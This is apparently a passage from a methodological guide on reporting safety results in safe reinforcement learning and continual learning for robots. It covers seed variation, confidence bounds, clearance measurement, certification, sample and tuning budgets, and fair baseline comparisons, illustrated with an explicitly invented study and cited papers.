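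Method G's results suggest that controllers differ between seeds. One seed had at least five of the six violations, which would happen only 0.8% of the time if violations fell on the five seeds at random. This variation between seeds doubles the standard error of G's violation rate, so its 500 episodes contain about as much information as 126 independent ones. The Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals above are therefore too narrow for a claim about Method G in general.

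In an extreme case from Yun and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a loop without crossing a ceiling 3 m above the ground. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of ten seeds. With CPO, 70% of the 10,000 episodes were safe, but the worst seed had no safe episodes. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Yun and colleagues instead calculated a safety rate for each seed and averaged the middle half of the seeds, which gave 83.3%, with a 95% interval from 33.3% to 100%.

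Episodes can depend on each other within a seed as well. Kwon and colleagues run ten episodes in a row on each Ant or half-cheetah task, with the same speed limit and budget, and the controller learns from the earlier ones, so the ten episodes contain less information than ten independent tests. Researchers can count each series as one unit, for example by reporting the share of series with at least one violation.

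### The simulator and the start states

Both of F's bounds apply only to the conditions in the test. Vincent and colleagues (2023) state that such bounds assume independent runs from the same distribution and a simulator that represents the real system exactly, including the uncertainty about where it starts. They concede that no simulator is exact, and they derive wider bounds for when the mismatch stays within a known limit. Without such a limit, a bound from simulation does not apply to a real robot.

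Something also has to vary between episodes. If a robot always starts in the same state and neither its controller nor the simulator is random, 100 episodes are 100 copies of one episode. In the experiments of Vincent and colleagues, the simulated robots moved without randomness, so only their starting states differed between runs. In the invented study, one of G's controllers collided in five of its 100 episodes, so something must have varied, but the researchers did not report what. Readers therefore cannot tell which starting positions F's 0.6% covers.

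GS and colleagues showed that a low failure rate can rise sharply when conditions change. Their point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions and in 3.0% with random errors in its actions. With random errors in its observations, half as large relative to their range, it failed in 38.9%. Each rate comes from 10,000 episodes, so chance cannot explain the rise to 38.9%. Even a very precise bound on the failure rate under normal conditions would not have predicted this rise.

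### Violations during training

Reporting "zero violations" for Method F would be true of evaluation but would omit the 40 training episodes with a collision. Someone who will only install the finished controller can ignore those episodes, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants the robot to keep learning after installation.

The Clopper-Pearson bound does not suit these 40 episodes because the controller changes during training, and the probability of a collision changes with it. All 40 may have happened in the first few hundred crossings, or most may have followed the doubling of the robot's mass. A count for each seed and task, with the time of each collision, would show whether Method F is dangerous only at first or again after every change.

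Violations can also occur while researchers collect data for a method that later learns without further trial and error. Safe AD and A-Lag learn from a teacher's recorded attempts. On a task with a simulated car, the teacher exceeded its budget in 12.7% of episodes, and a less skilled version of the teacher did so in 33.4%. The violation rates Kwon and colleagues report for the two methods exclude these episodes.

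### The CORE-RL certificate

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a buyer who has to accept or reject a finished controller without seeing how it works. The buyer runs 10,000 episodes under each set of conditions and counts an episode as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or exceeds its cost budget. Counting incomplete tasks as failures keeps a controller from passing by ending its episodes early, before much cost accumulates. The controller passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

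The certificate has an overall confidence of 90% across nine combinations of errors in observations and actions. If each of nine independent bounds had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 61%. GS and colleagues therefore divide the 10% by nine and allow each bound a 1.1% chance of being wrong.

They tested four algorithms on three simulated robots. Without added errors, only the Lagrangian version of TRPO passed, and only on two of the robots:

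| Robot | Failed episodes | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Point robot | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |

The car failed in fewer than 5% of its episodes, but the data could not rule out a true failure rate above 5%. A buyer who looked only at the observed rate would have accepted the car.

GS and colleagues trained one controller per algorithm and robot, with a single seed. One run is enough for their purpose, since the buyer will use the same controller that was tested, but it is almost no evidence about the algorithm. After one successful training run, the upper bound on the chance that the next one fails is still 95%. The table therefore does not show that the Lagrangian version of TRPO is generally safer than the other three algorithms.

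CORE-RL also includes a lower bound on mean reward, which is much less useful because it assumes only that rewards lie within a certain range. For the point robot, the mean reward was 21.72 and the lower bound was −278.27.

To save effort, GS and colleagues suggest that buyers could start with fewer episodes and add more only while a pass remains possible. By their calculation, a buyer can certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence after 45 episodes without a failure, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. Each number is correct if the buyer chose it in advance. But a buyer who checks at each of these points and stops at the first pass would accept a controller with a true failure rate of 5% about 20% of the time, twice as often as the stated confidence allows. Vincent and colleagues warn against this practice in their 2024 paper and recommend confidence sequences, which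 are bounds that remain valid however often researchers look at the data.

### Reporting the worst seed and the largest violation

Yun and colleagues compared eight methods, with 10,000 evaluation episodes per method on each of their two main tasks. They used separate short tests to choose one controller per seed before the main evaluation. Their own method, PS2-RL, has a safety filter that keeps a path back to a known safe region available at all times. These are some of their results for the quadrotor:

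| Method | Safe episodes | Safe episodes in worst seed | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| SAC with a large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

The last two columns contain information missing from the average. SAC with a large fixed penalty was almost always safe on every seed, and its worst breach was 4 mm. CPO's 70% average combines safe controllers with completely unsafe ones.

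PS2-RL reports no violations in 10,000 episodes, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the average violation rate of its ten controllers. The chance that a new training run produces a controller with a violation in 1,000 episodes could still be as high as 26%, because the paper has only ten runs. The main evidence for safety is a proof by Yun and colleagues that the filter keeps the system safe whatever the trained controller proposes, provided that the equations of motion are correct and the robot starts where the filter can still keep it safe. They chose starting states that meet the second condition, so the 10,000 episodes do not test starts outside the region the proof covers.

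In a further test, the quadrotor also had to stay between two walls. All ten controllers were safe in every episode, but the ten seeds were not fully independent because the controllers shared one learned backup controller, the part of the filter that steers the robot back to the safe region. Yun and colleagues trained this backup controller only once for the test, so the results cannot show how much the method's performance depends on that training run.

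## Measuring clearance from obstacles

A violation rate does not show how close the robot came to an obstacle in the episodes without a collision. Method F's 500 evaluation episodes could all be wide passes or all be near misses. Researchers therefore also report clearance. For a round robot and a round obstacle,

clearance = distance between centres − robot's radius − obstacle's radius.

When the clearance is negative, its size is the depth of penetration.

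### Distances that are not clearances

Some papers measure clearance from the robot's centre rather than its surface. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports a minimum clearance of 0.25 m for a real drone and compares it with the drone's radius of 0.22 m. This comparison suggests that the clearance was measured from the drone's centre. If so, only 3 cm separated the drone's surface from the obstacle. Other controllers steer a point in front of a car's axle. *LACART* (2026) shows that the clearance of this point can exceed the clearance of the car's body by as much as the distance between the point and the axle.

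Simplifying a robot's shape can make its measured clearance too small or too large. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) represents a four-legged robot by a disc that encloses it. The disc adds about 5 cm lengthwise and 35 cm sideways, so a robot walking 30 cm from a wall beside it would have a measured clearance of −5 cm. Because the disc encloses the robot, this method never misses a collision. But in one CRAX task, Tomilin and colleagues detect contact only at separate points along a robot arm, so they could miss a small overlap with an obstacle between two points.

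Other studies measure clearance from a boundary outside the obstacle. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) reports minimum clearances of 0.000 and 0.001 m for a simulated quadrotor, measured from a boundary that includes a 45 cm safety margin. The quadrotor therefore came no closer than about 45 cm to the obstacles.

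### Four summaries of clearance

Each episode has a smallest clearance, and researchers can summarise these episode minima in several ways.

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Smallest value in one episode | How close did the robot come on this run? |
| Smallest value over all episodes | How close did it come on the worst run so far? |
| Mean of the episode minima | How close does it come on average? |
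| 5th percentile of the episode minima | What clearance does it keep on all but the closest 5% of runs? |

The mean of the minimum clearances can be well above zero even when some episodes end in a collision. If nine episodes have a minimum clearance of 30 cm and one has an overlap of 5 cm, counted as −5 cm, the mean is 26.5 cm.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows how mean minimum clearance can measure the room a robot arm has left when obstacles grow. The study trained the arm to reach past pillars with a radius of 30 mm, using 30 seeds per method, and then tested it with thicker pillars. With an extra reward term for keeping away from the pillars, the mean was 47.9 mm at the original radius and 22.9 mm when the radius grew by 25 mm, exactly the drop expected if the arm kept to its old path. Without the extra term, the mean was only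 9.6 mm at the original radius. When the radius grew by 5 mm, the mean was still positive for 87% of the seeds, but the arm reached its target safely in only 69.3% of episodes.

A percentile over steps measures something different from a percentile over episodes. *TRACE* (2026) compares a robot controller with and without a gate that sometimes intervenes, using 1,150 episodes for each. Over all steps, the distance to the nearest obstacle differed by at most 1.5 cm between the two at every reported percentile. Without the gate, 201 episodes ended in a collision, compared with 184 with it. This difference could be due to chance, but the step percentiles would probably have missed a real difference too, because the final steps of those 201 episodes make up only 0.15% of about 136,000 steps.

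### What can happen between two recordings

A simulator that records positions ten times a second can miss the closest approach. Suppose the obstacles are fixed, the robot's speed is at most *v*, and two recordings Δt apart give clearances c₁ and c₂. Clearance cannot change faster than the robot moves. At time *t* after the first recording, it is therefore at least c₁ − vt and also at least c₂ − v(Δt − t). The first limit falls over time and the second rises, so the lowest possible clearance is where they meet:

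(c₁ + c₂ − vΔt) / 2.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *ART-TEB*, use the same bound to check planned paths. If a robot is not round, turning can bring a corner closer to an obstacle, so they use the distance travelled plus the angle turned times the radius of a circle around the robot. If the obstacle moves too, *v* must include its speed.

In the invented study, the robot can travel 10 cm between recordings. If two successive recordings both gave F's smallest clearance of 0.02 m, the clearance in between could have been as low as

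(0.02 + 0.02 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.03 m.

F's zero violations therefore do not rule out contact. Two consecutive recordings of 0.05 m would rule out an overlap, because the clearance between them could not fall below zero. Recording 100 times a second would rule out contact even with two consecutive clearances of 0.02 m, because the clearance between them would be at least 0.015 m.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the robot can instantly reverse direction at full speed. If the robot's acceleration is at most *a* and it is equally far from a flat wall at both recordings, it can have come at most aΔt²/8 closer between them. A robot that needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², so it can have come at most 2.5 mm closer. The researchers could probably rule out contact by reporting how hard the robot can brake.

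Researchers can also refine the check only where it is inconclusive. *LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far each part of a robot arm can move during an interval, and halves any interval in which it cannot prove a clearance of more than 10 mm, up to nine times. In a test on 160 simulated motions, a separate check at 250 states per second found collisions in 21, and LARC approved none of them. A rejection does not show that the arm would collide, because LARC also rejected 27 of the 139 motions in which the separate check found no collision. This happened partly because the shapes it uses to model the arm are slightly larger than the arm.

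### Control time steps and penetration depth

Long gaps between control updates can cause collisions as well as hide them. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulates a "Dubins car", which has a fixed speed (here 0.3 m/s) and a limited turning rate, among four round obstacles. The safety filter computes in advance the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and takes over when the car reaches the edge of that set. If the filter can act only every 0.2 seconds, the car may enter the set before the filter can act. A second version takes over earlier, whenever the car could enter the set before the next update.

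Borquez ran each version 100 times at each time step. He gave both filters exact equations and positions, and deliberately used a controller that ignores obstacles.

| Time step | Travel per step | Safe runs, original filter | Median penetration, original filter | Safe runs, early filter | Median penetration, early filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 30 mm | 11 | 15.7 mm | 67 | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 60 mm | 5 | 27.8 mm | 82 | 5.7 mm |
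| 0.3 s | 90 mm | 6 | 35.7 mm | 85 | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 120 mm | 6 | 46.1 mm | 86 | 12.1 mm |

With the original filter, the number of safe runs barely changed between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, but the collisions became much deeper. The violation rate alone would not have shown this.

Penetration is undefined for a run without a collision, so the medians describe only the failed runs. At least 89 of 100 runs failed with the original filter, and between 14 and 33 failed with the early filter. The early filter's medians are therefore less certain and exclude the runs it made safe.

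The early filter still failed in at least 14% of runs. Borquez attributes this to the filter's set of unsafe states, which assumes a controller that can react at any moment, even after the filter has taken over. He computed that set on a grid with points 2 cm apart, which is more than any of the early filter's median penetrations, so grid error may also have contributed.

### The smallest value depends on the number of episodes

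Adding episodes can lower the overall minimum clearance but never raise it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and researchers test one in 100 episodes and the other in 500. Each of the 600 episodes is equally likely to have the smallest clearance, so the method with 500 episodes will look worse five times out of six. Researchers should compare minima from equal numbers of episodes or use a percentile instead.

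An overall minimum supports a statement about future episodes, by the same calculation as the bound on a violation rate after no violations. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of further episodes will stay at or above the smallest value seen in 59 independent episodes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This holds for any distribution of clearances. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) shows that the required number of episodes depends only on the confidence and on the share of episodes that may fall below the minimum. F's 500 episodes support the claim that at least 99.4% of further episodes will have a recorded clearance of 0.02 m or more. As with violation rates, this applies only to the five tested controllers under the same conditions, and it does not limit how deep a collision could be in the remaining 0.6%.

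The statement also applies only to the controller that was tested. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) first verifies a safe controller in this way, then repeats the verification after further learning because learning produces a different controller. In continual learning, researchers would need a new set of episodes after every task.

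### How recent papers treat failed trials

Papers also differ in how they count trials that end in a collision or run out of time. *Settling* (2026), a study of path planning around obstacles, averages the minimum clearance from every trial, including negative values. Its table lists a 1% collision rate for the new method, but the path counted as a collision kept a clearance of about 0.017, which was below the required 0.02.

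*AirPlayground* (2026) measures a drone's clearance from a single obstacle chosen before each flight, so the clearance does not reflect collisions with other obstacles. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, tested how well a four-legged robot avoids rolling balls. They report the minimum value of a safety function, which is zero at an obstacle's edge and positive in free space but is not a distance. In one condition they could not measure this function at the ball's closest approach, and they mark the published value as an upper bound.

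*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) averages the smallest clearance in each trial but counts every failed trial as zero, including those that ran out of time.

| Source | What it measures | Treatment of failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| *Settling* | Distance from the obstacle's physical surface | Keeps the measured value, even if negative |
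| Rahmadiansah | Distance from a boundary with a 45 cm margin | Keeps the measured value, even if negative |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Value of a safety function | Counts them as zero in a combined score |
| Yoo and colleagues | Distance between surfaces | Counts them as zero, including timeouts |

Counting failed trials as zero clearance keeps a robot from scoring well by standing still, but the score is then the success rate times the mean clearance in successful trials, not a typical distance. In a simulated lobby, a robot with an older filter called NeRF-CBF avoided collisions in 76% of trials but reached its goal in only 22%, and its score was 0.11 m. Dividing by the success rate gives a mean clearance of about 0.50 m in the successful trials. Without a filter, the score was 0.30 m and the success rate 65%, which gives 0.46 m. The older filter scored badly mainly because 54% of its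 trials ran out of time.

In an outdoor scene, Yoo and colleagues' own filter raised the score from 0.26 to 0.35 m and the success rate from 63% to 87%. Dividing each score by its success rate gives a mean clearance in successful trials of about 0.4 m in both cases. The score therefore rose because the robot succeeded more often, not because it kept farther from obstacles in successful trials.

### Task completion and filter interventions

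A robot can easily gain clearance by doing its task less well, so researchers should report both clearance and task performance. *ColNav* (2026) reports both for a robot among moving obstacles. In one scenario, the new collision checker gave three times the clearance of the strongest baseline and added 8.2% to the time to reach the goal. But the times include only successful runs, so a method that fails on the slowest runs can look faster than it is.

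Researchers should also count how often the filter changes the controller's action. Rahmadiansah sent his quadrotor along the same route at 0.6 to 1.6 times the original speed. The minimum clearance stayed between 0.000 and 0.008 m, but the share of changed commands rose from 36% to 52%. This share includes commands that only exceeded the acceleration limit, so it overstates how often the filter itself intervened. In another test, he lowered the acceleration limit to 0.5 m/s², and the filter found no safe command at 352 recorded steps. The quadrotor then followed its planned route more closely than at any higher limit because it failed to steer around the obstacles.

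In the drone study with a minimum clearance of 0.25 m, the drone had no recorded contact in three real flights. However, an operator could end a flight if the drone came too close, so the filter alone may not have prevented every collision.

In the invented study, the robot failed some crossings on task A after learning task B. If it stopped far from the obstacles in those crossings, its mean clearance may have risen as its performance fell. The study does not report how often the filter intervened for either method, so it is unclear what the robot forgot. Intervention counts on task A before and after the robot learned task B would show whether the controller still avoided obstacles by itself or relied more on the filter.

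## Accounting for every sample used

A paper about Method F might report that the robot learned both crossings in 200,000 steps. That is the length of one training run, but the researchers needed about 17.1 million steps to get their results. A result's sample budget is all the data used to produce it, including data for tuning, training and evaluation. Unless the paper reports this budget, readers cannot tell how much work it would take to get the same result on another robot.

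### What counts as a sample

Papers on safe control and continual learning use the word "sample" for several different things.

| Use | One sample | Cost on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A step the robot takes while it learns | Time, wear and collisions |
| Tuning | A step in a trial run whose settings the researchers may discard | The same, possibly with worse settings |
| Prior data | A recorded step or image from an earlier source, such as a demonstration | Time and collisions during the recording |
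| Run-time checks | A possible future that a filter simulates before the robot acts | Computing time at every decision |
| Evaluation | A test episode with a trained controller | Time and collisions |
| Certification | A test episode that counts towards a guarantee | The same, often for many more episodes |

Researchers should list training steps separately from simulated futures. A training step on a real robot can end in a collision, while simulating a possible future takes a tiny fraction of a second and cannot damage anything.

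Prior data, such as the teacher's episodes that A-Lag learned from, are easy to overlook because someone else may have collected them. Certification can take far more episodes than training. The CORE-RL certificate requires 90,000 episodes per controller, while each of F's controllers trained for 1,000.

The same episodes can be used to both evaluate and certify a controller, as F's 500 were. But episodes used to choose the controller's settings cannot also be used to certify it, because the researchers kept whichever settings happened to do well in those episodes.

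### The full account for Method F

If every tuning run was as long as a final run, the account for F is:

| Use | Calculation | Steps | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 5 seeds × 200,000 steps | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Tuning | 40 settings × 2 seeds × 200,000 steps | 16,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Evaluation | 500 episodes × 200 steps | 100,000 | 500 |
| Total | | 17,100,000 | 85,500 |

Tuning accounts for 94% of Method F's 17.1 million steps, a total that excludes any test episodes the researchers used to score the 40 settings. Method G used 1.1 million steps without tuning, so F used more than 15 times as much data. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need less than six hours for 200,000 steps but almost 20 days for 17.1 million.

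Nobody counted the violations in the 80,000 tuning episodes. If the rate had been 0.8%, as in F's final training, there would have been 640 collisions. The true number may well be higher, because some of the 39 rejected settings probably did badly. The researchers could have recorded these collisions without any extra runs.

### What 757 samples guarantee

Drawing many samples at run time does not necessarily provide strong evidence of safety, because the samples may support a different claim. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that checks each proposed action by first computing where it would take the robot. From there, the filter draws 757 random sequences of further actions and simulates each one 20 steps ahead. If at least one sequence avoids every obstacle, the filter allows the action and stores the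 safest sequence as a backup. If all 757 fail, the robot follows the backup stored earlier.

The number of samples comes from the formula

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

Here ε is the largest acceptable probability that another randomly drawn sequence would have been safe, and β is the accepted probability of error. Park and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, so N must be at least 20 × (36.84 + 1) = 756.8.

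The guarantee is that when the filter overrides an action, almost certainly at most 10% of the sequences it could have drawn were safe. This limits needless overrides but not the violation rate. The filter's safety has a separate proof, which assumes that the model of the robot is exact, that the filter finds a safe sequence at the first step, and that every stored sequence ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still among fixed obstacles. Under these conditions, a filter that drew only one sample per check would be just as safe but would override the controller more often.

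The bound on a violation rate after zero violations uses similar reasoning. That simpler calculation gives 350 samples for this filter with the same ε and β, less than half as many as the general formula.

Park and colleagues also tested how much the number of samples matters. They placed a simulated robot at every free point of a fine grid and counted the points at which the filter overrode the controller. They sampled sequences with SV-MPC, which can spread them over several routes around the obstacles, and with CEM, which concentrates them around one.

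| Samples per check | ε | Overrides with SV-MPC | Overrides with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 0.2 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 0.1 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 0.01 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Taking 20 times as many samples reduced overrides by less than 4%, while switching from CEM to SV-MPC reduced them by almost a fifth. In one run, the robot got stuck with CEM but reached its goal with SV-MPC. Both versions have the same guarantee because it refers only to sequences the filter could have drawn. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is therefore not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

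The evidence on collisions comes from a different experiment, in which vehicles crossed an intersection without traffic lights. A learned controller caused collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of them. Even with no collisions in 100 cases, the true collision rate for each number of vehicles could be as high as about 3%, so the test alone provides far less certainty than 10⁻¹⁶ might suggest. With five vehicles, the filter also intervened in 23 cases that would have ended without a collision anyway.

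Simulating 757 sequences of 20 steps takes 15,140 simulated steps per decision. If Method F worked this way, a 200-step crossing would require about 3 million. These steps do not count toward the 17.1 million, because the robot does not carry them out, but the computer must finish them in the time between decisions. Papers on such filters should report the number of simulated steps, the time per decision and the computer used.

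### When to charge a method for its tuning

How many of F's 16 million tuning steps to count per robot depends on whether the tuning must be repeated. If every new robot needs its own search over 40 settings, each one requires all 16 million steps. If the chosen settings work unchanged on 100 robots, each robot's share is 160,000 steps, less than one training run.

Researchers can count the samples used for tuning once, rather than again for each new task, if they show that the settings also work on tasks that weren't used to choose them. The invented study does not show this, because the researchers tuned and tested F on the same course. Until someone tries F's settings elsewhere, its users should expect to need more samples to retune it for a new task.

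The same rule applies to default settings. G's defaults may have come from a long search, but a user who installs G does not have to repeat it. If the defaults work poorly on the new course, G also needs tuning, and its total of 1.1 million steps is misleadingly low. Tuning can even change which method performs best, as it did in CRAX.

In continual learning, tuning on a whole sequence of tasks also requires data from tasks that the system is not supposed to have encountered yet. For example, a Mars rover's designers cannot try 40 settings on terrain that the rover will reach next year.

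### Tuning on one sequence and testing on another

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, criticise the usual practice of choosing settings on a sequence of tasks and then reporting results on the same sequence. Many studies have even chosen settings by their performance on the test data. Cha and Cho propose a protocol in two phases:

1. Researchers build a sequence of tasks from one dataset, try 30 randomly chosen settings in five task orders each, and keep the best.
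2. They build a sequence with the same number of tasks and classes from another dataset. They train on it in five orders with the settings from the first phase and report only these results.

Cha and Cho ran more than 8,000 experiments with this protocol, all on class-incremental image classification. In one, they used two non-overlapping sets of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the first set, used for tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the second set, the recent methods FOSTER and MEMO did much worse than several older ones. Another recent method, BEEF, repeatedly broke down during training. DER, from 2021, did well on both sets, but its network grows with every task.

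The results were similar for methods that start from a pretrained network. RanPAC and the newer EASE performed about equally well on the bird photographs used for tuning, but EASE did much worse than RanPAC on two other datasets. In some later tests, however, RanPAC's accuracy varied widely from run to run.

The random search is unlikely to have caused most of the reversals, because the settings it found in the first phase usually did better than the published ones. More likely, the recent methods' settings suited only the data on which the researchers had chosen them. The protocol may still favour simple methods, since 30 random combinations cover fewer of the options for a method with many settings.

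This protocol directly tests whether tuning needs to be done only once. For Method F, the researchers would choose the settings on the present course, move the obstacles, and then train and evaluate F on the new course without changing the settings.

### Tuning on the start of a lifetime

A second dataset helps only if it resembles what the system will meet later. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning on the beginning of the actual task instead. If an experiment lasts *n* steps, researchers may run each setting for only *k* percent of those steps. They then fix the best setting and train a new system with it for all *n* steps.

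In one test, the learning algorithm DQN moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two of its input numbers swapped places every 10,000 steps. With k = 1, the tuning runs covered 1% of the 10-million-step experiment, which is 100,000 steps and 10 of about 1,000 swaps. With the settings chosen from those runs, DQN did well at first, but its performance then collapsed. The same happened when DQN had to balance a pole under rules that never changed, so changing conditions cannot be the whole explanation.

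Short tuning runs favoured settings that learn fast. Compared with tuning over the whole lifetime, they led to a learning rate ten times as high in the catching task and a tenth as much exploration in the pole task. A system with such settings improves quickly but may be unable to keep learning steadily.

Mesbahi and colleagues also tested SAC on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. They tuned SAC's settings on 1% of the experiment, which included only walking. The tuned SAC learned to walk faster than SAC with the default settings, but it learned almost nothing after the switch to running.

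Several additions designed to keep a network able to learn reduced the damage, but none was reliable in every setting. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights helped most in a large grid world whose rewards changed, but it made SAC worse on the four-legged robot. Results also depended on *k*, the percentage of the lifetime used for tuning. In the grid world, layer normalisation did fairly well after tuning on 1% of the lifetime but badly after tuning on 20%.

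The rule limits the length of each tuning run but not the number of runs. For the catching task, Mesbahi and colleagues list values that combine into 960 settings, with ten seeds for each. If they tried every combination, tuning on "1%" took 960 million steps, or 96 lifetimes. Researchers who use the rule should report the total number of tuning steps as well as *k*.

In the invented study, k = 50 would end tuning just before the robot's mass doubles. The search would take 8 million steps instead of 16 million, and F would be tested on the heavier robot with settings chosen without using that robot. The actual search covered both tasks, so the researchers may have picked settings that suit this particular change.

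### Continual learning with limited computation

A method can also use the same data as other methods but do more computation with them. GDumb, for example, retrains for every test, which is only practical if computation isn't limited. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same amount of computation for each new batch of data, but let it store all old images because storage is cheap. They estimated that keeping one well-known dataset online costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100.

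Their baseline trains on images drawn at random from everything seen so far. In most of the experiments, it had 400 updates per batch of new ImageNet photographs or 100 per batch of landmark photographs. Methods that do extra work for each update had fewer. Those that search for the most useful old images had half as many, and distillation methods, which also train the network to match its earlier version's outputs, had two thirds as many.

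No method consistently beat the baseline. On ImageNet, the best distillation method was about one percentage point behind the baseline, with an average accuracy of 54.9% against 55.9% in one test and 64.0% against 64.9% in another. Such small differences mean little, because Prabhu and colleagues used a single data order for each test. On the landmark photographs, the difference was much larger, 26.4% against 35.7%.

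The amount of computation explains part of the gap. The distillation method finished 11.4 points behind the baseline with 40 updates per batch of landmark photographs, but only 3.9 points behind with 400. It might have caught up with even more computation, but Prabhu and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that simple replay is hard to beat when computation is limited and storage is not.

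### Continual learning with limited memory

Methods also store different things, such as old images, old weights or new parts of the network. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converted all of these into megabytes and compared 19 methods on that scale.

Among methods that train a network from scratch, more memory usually improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of the replay method iCaRL rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. Methods that start from a pretrained network needed less memory. RanPAC reached 90.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 16 MB. On another dataset, increasing RanPAC's memory from 16 to 439 MB raised its accuracy by 1.2 points.

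The comparison leaves out the memory for the main network because the networks differ in size and Li and colleagues wanted to compare only what each method adds. But the pretrained network behind RanPAC has about 86 million weights, or roughly 340 MB at four bytes each. On a device that already runs this network, 16 MB is the right number. On an empty device, RanPAC needs more than 350 MB, and someone also had to collect the images for pretraining.

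### Limits that favour a method

Any limit on computation or memory favours some methods. Not counting storage helps replay, and not counting the main network helps methods with a large pretrained one. *MIITA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the size of a limit can matter. Its method helps small language models learn new tasks without changing their weights, by storing compact corrections to the model's internal state instead of old examples.

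The main comparison limits memory to 1% of the size of the training data. On a set of 15 language tasks, MIITA scored 40.6 with the smallest model, and a replay method called FOREVER scored 32.8. MIITA stayed well ahead with limits from 0.1% to 2%, but FOREVER became the best method when memory was practically unlimited. Reporting only one of these limits could therefore have made either method look better, depending on the limit chosen.

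A limit that favours a method can still be appropriate if it matches the intended use. A small device may have room for only 1% of the data, while a company with large servers may care more about computing time. Researchers should state the intended use and choose the limit before they see results. They should also test smaller and larger limits, because readers may have other uses in mind.

### Reporting results for several budgets

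Researchers report results across budgets by running every method at several budget levels, each perhaps two to ten times the last. They count computation, memory and robot steps separately, because a method can save one by using more of another. A graph of performance against budget shows where one method overtakes another. Safety studies need a second graph for the violation rate.

The most useful budget to vary for Methods F and G is the number of settings tried. Each setting takes 400,000 steps, and final training and evaluation add 1.1 million.

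| Settings tried | Total steps per method | Results for F | Results for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (defaults) | 1.1 million | missing | available |
| 5 | 3.1 million | missing | missing |
| 10 | 5.1 million | missing | missing |
| 20 | 9.1 million | missing | missing |
| 40 | 17.1 million | available | missing |

No row has results for both methods, so the study does not compare them at any common budget. Running F with its default settings would complete a row with the fewest extra steps, 1.1 million. For the rows in between, the researchers can reuse F's tuning data, but G would need its own search. For F, they would pick 5, 10 or 20 of the 40 settings at random, keep the one with the best tuning score and train it with new seeds. New seeds are necessary because the best of several settings, each tried with two seeds, may have scored well by luck. They should repeat the random choice a few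 times, since one group of five may include an unusually good setting.

If F had fewer collisions than G in every row, a user could prefer it on this course regardless of how much tuning they could do. If F had fewer collisions only with 20 or more settings, it would be the better choice only for someone who can run about 9 million steps.

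## Comparing a method with baselines

A fair comparison changes only the method. Every method gets the same information, tuning effort and training data, and has to meet the same safety target. In the invented study, Methods F and G had the same course and 200,000 training steps per seed. But the researchers tuned only F, and they did not report what information about the robot either filter received.

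### What to hold equal

Safety methods differ in what they know before they start. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, describe a robot's motion as

rate of change of the state = f(state) + g(state) × action.

Here *f* is how the state changes without any action, and *g* is the effect of an action. Their method needs no model of *f*, but it does need the directions in which actions push the state and roughly how strongly they push. Some earlier methods assume that *g* is known exactly, and others need a simulator to try out actions. Ray, Nakahira and Kar also prove that a filter without a model of *f* cannot guarantee safety from a single reading of the state, even if it is given *g*. Their method can guarantee safety when it has a short history of states and actions. A filter that receives only the current position may therefore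 perform worse than one that also receives the previous position, even if its rule is just as good. If Method F adapts using the robot's past movements, the researchers should give the same readings to every filter that can use them, and list what each filter received.

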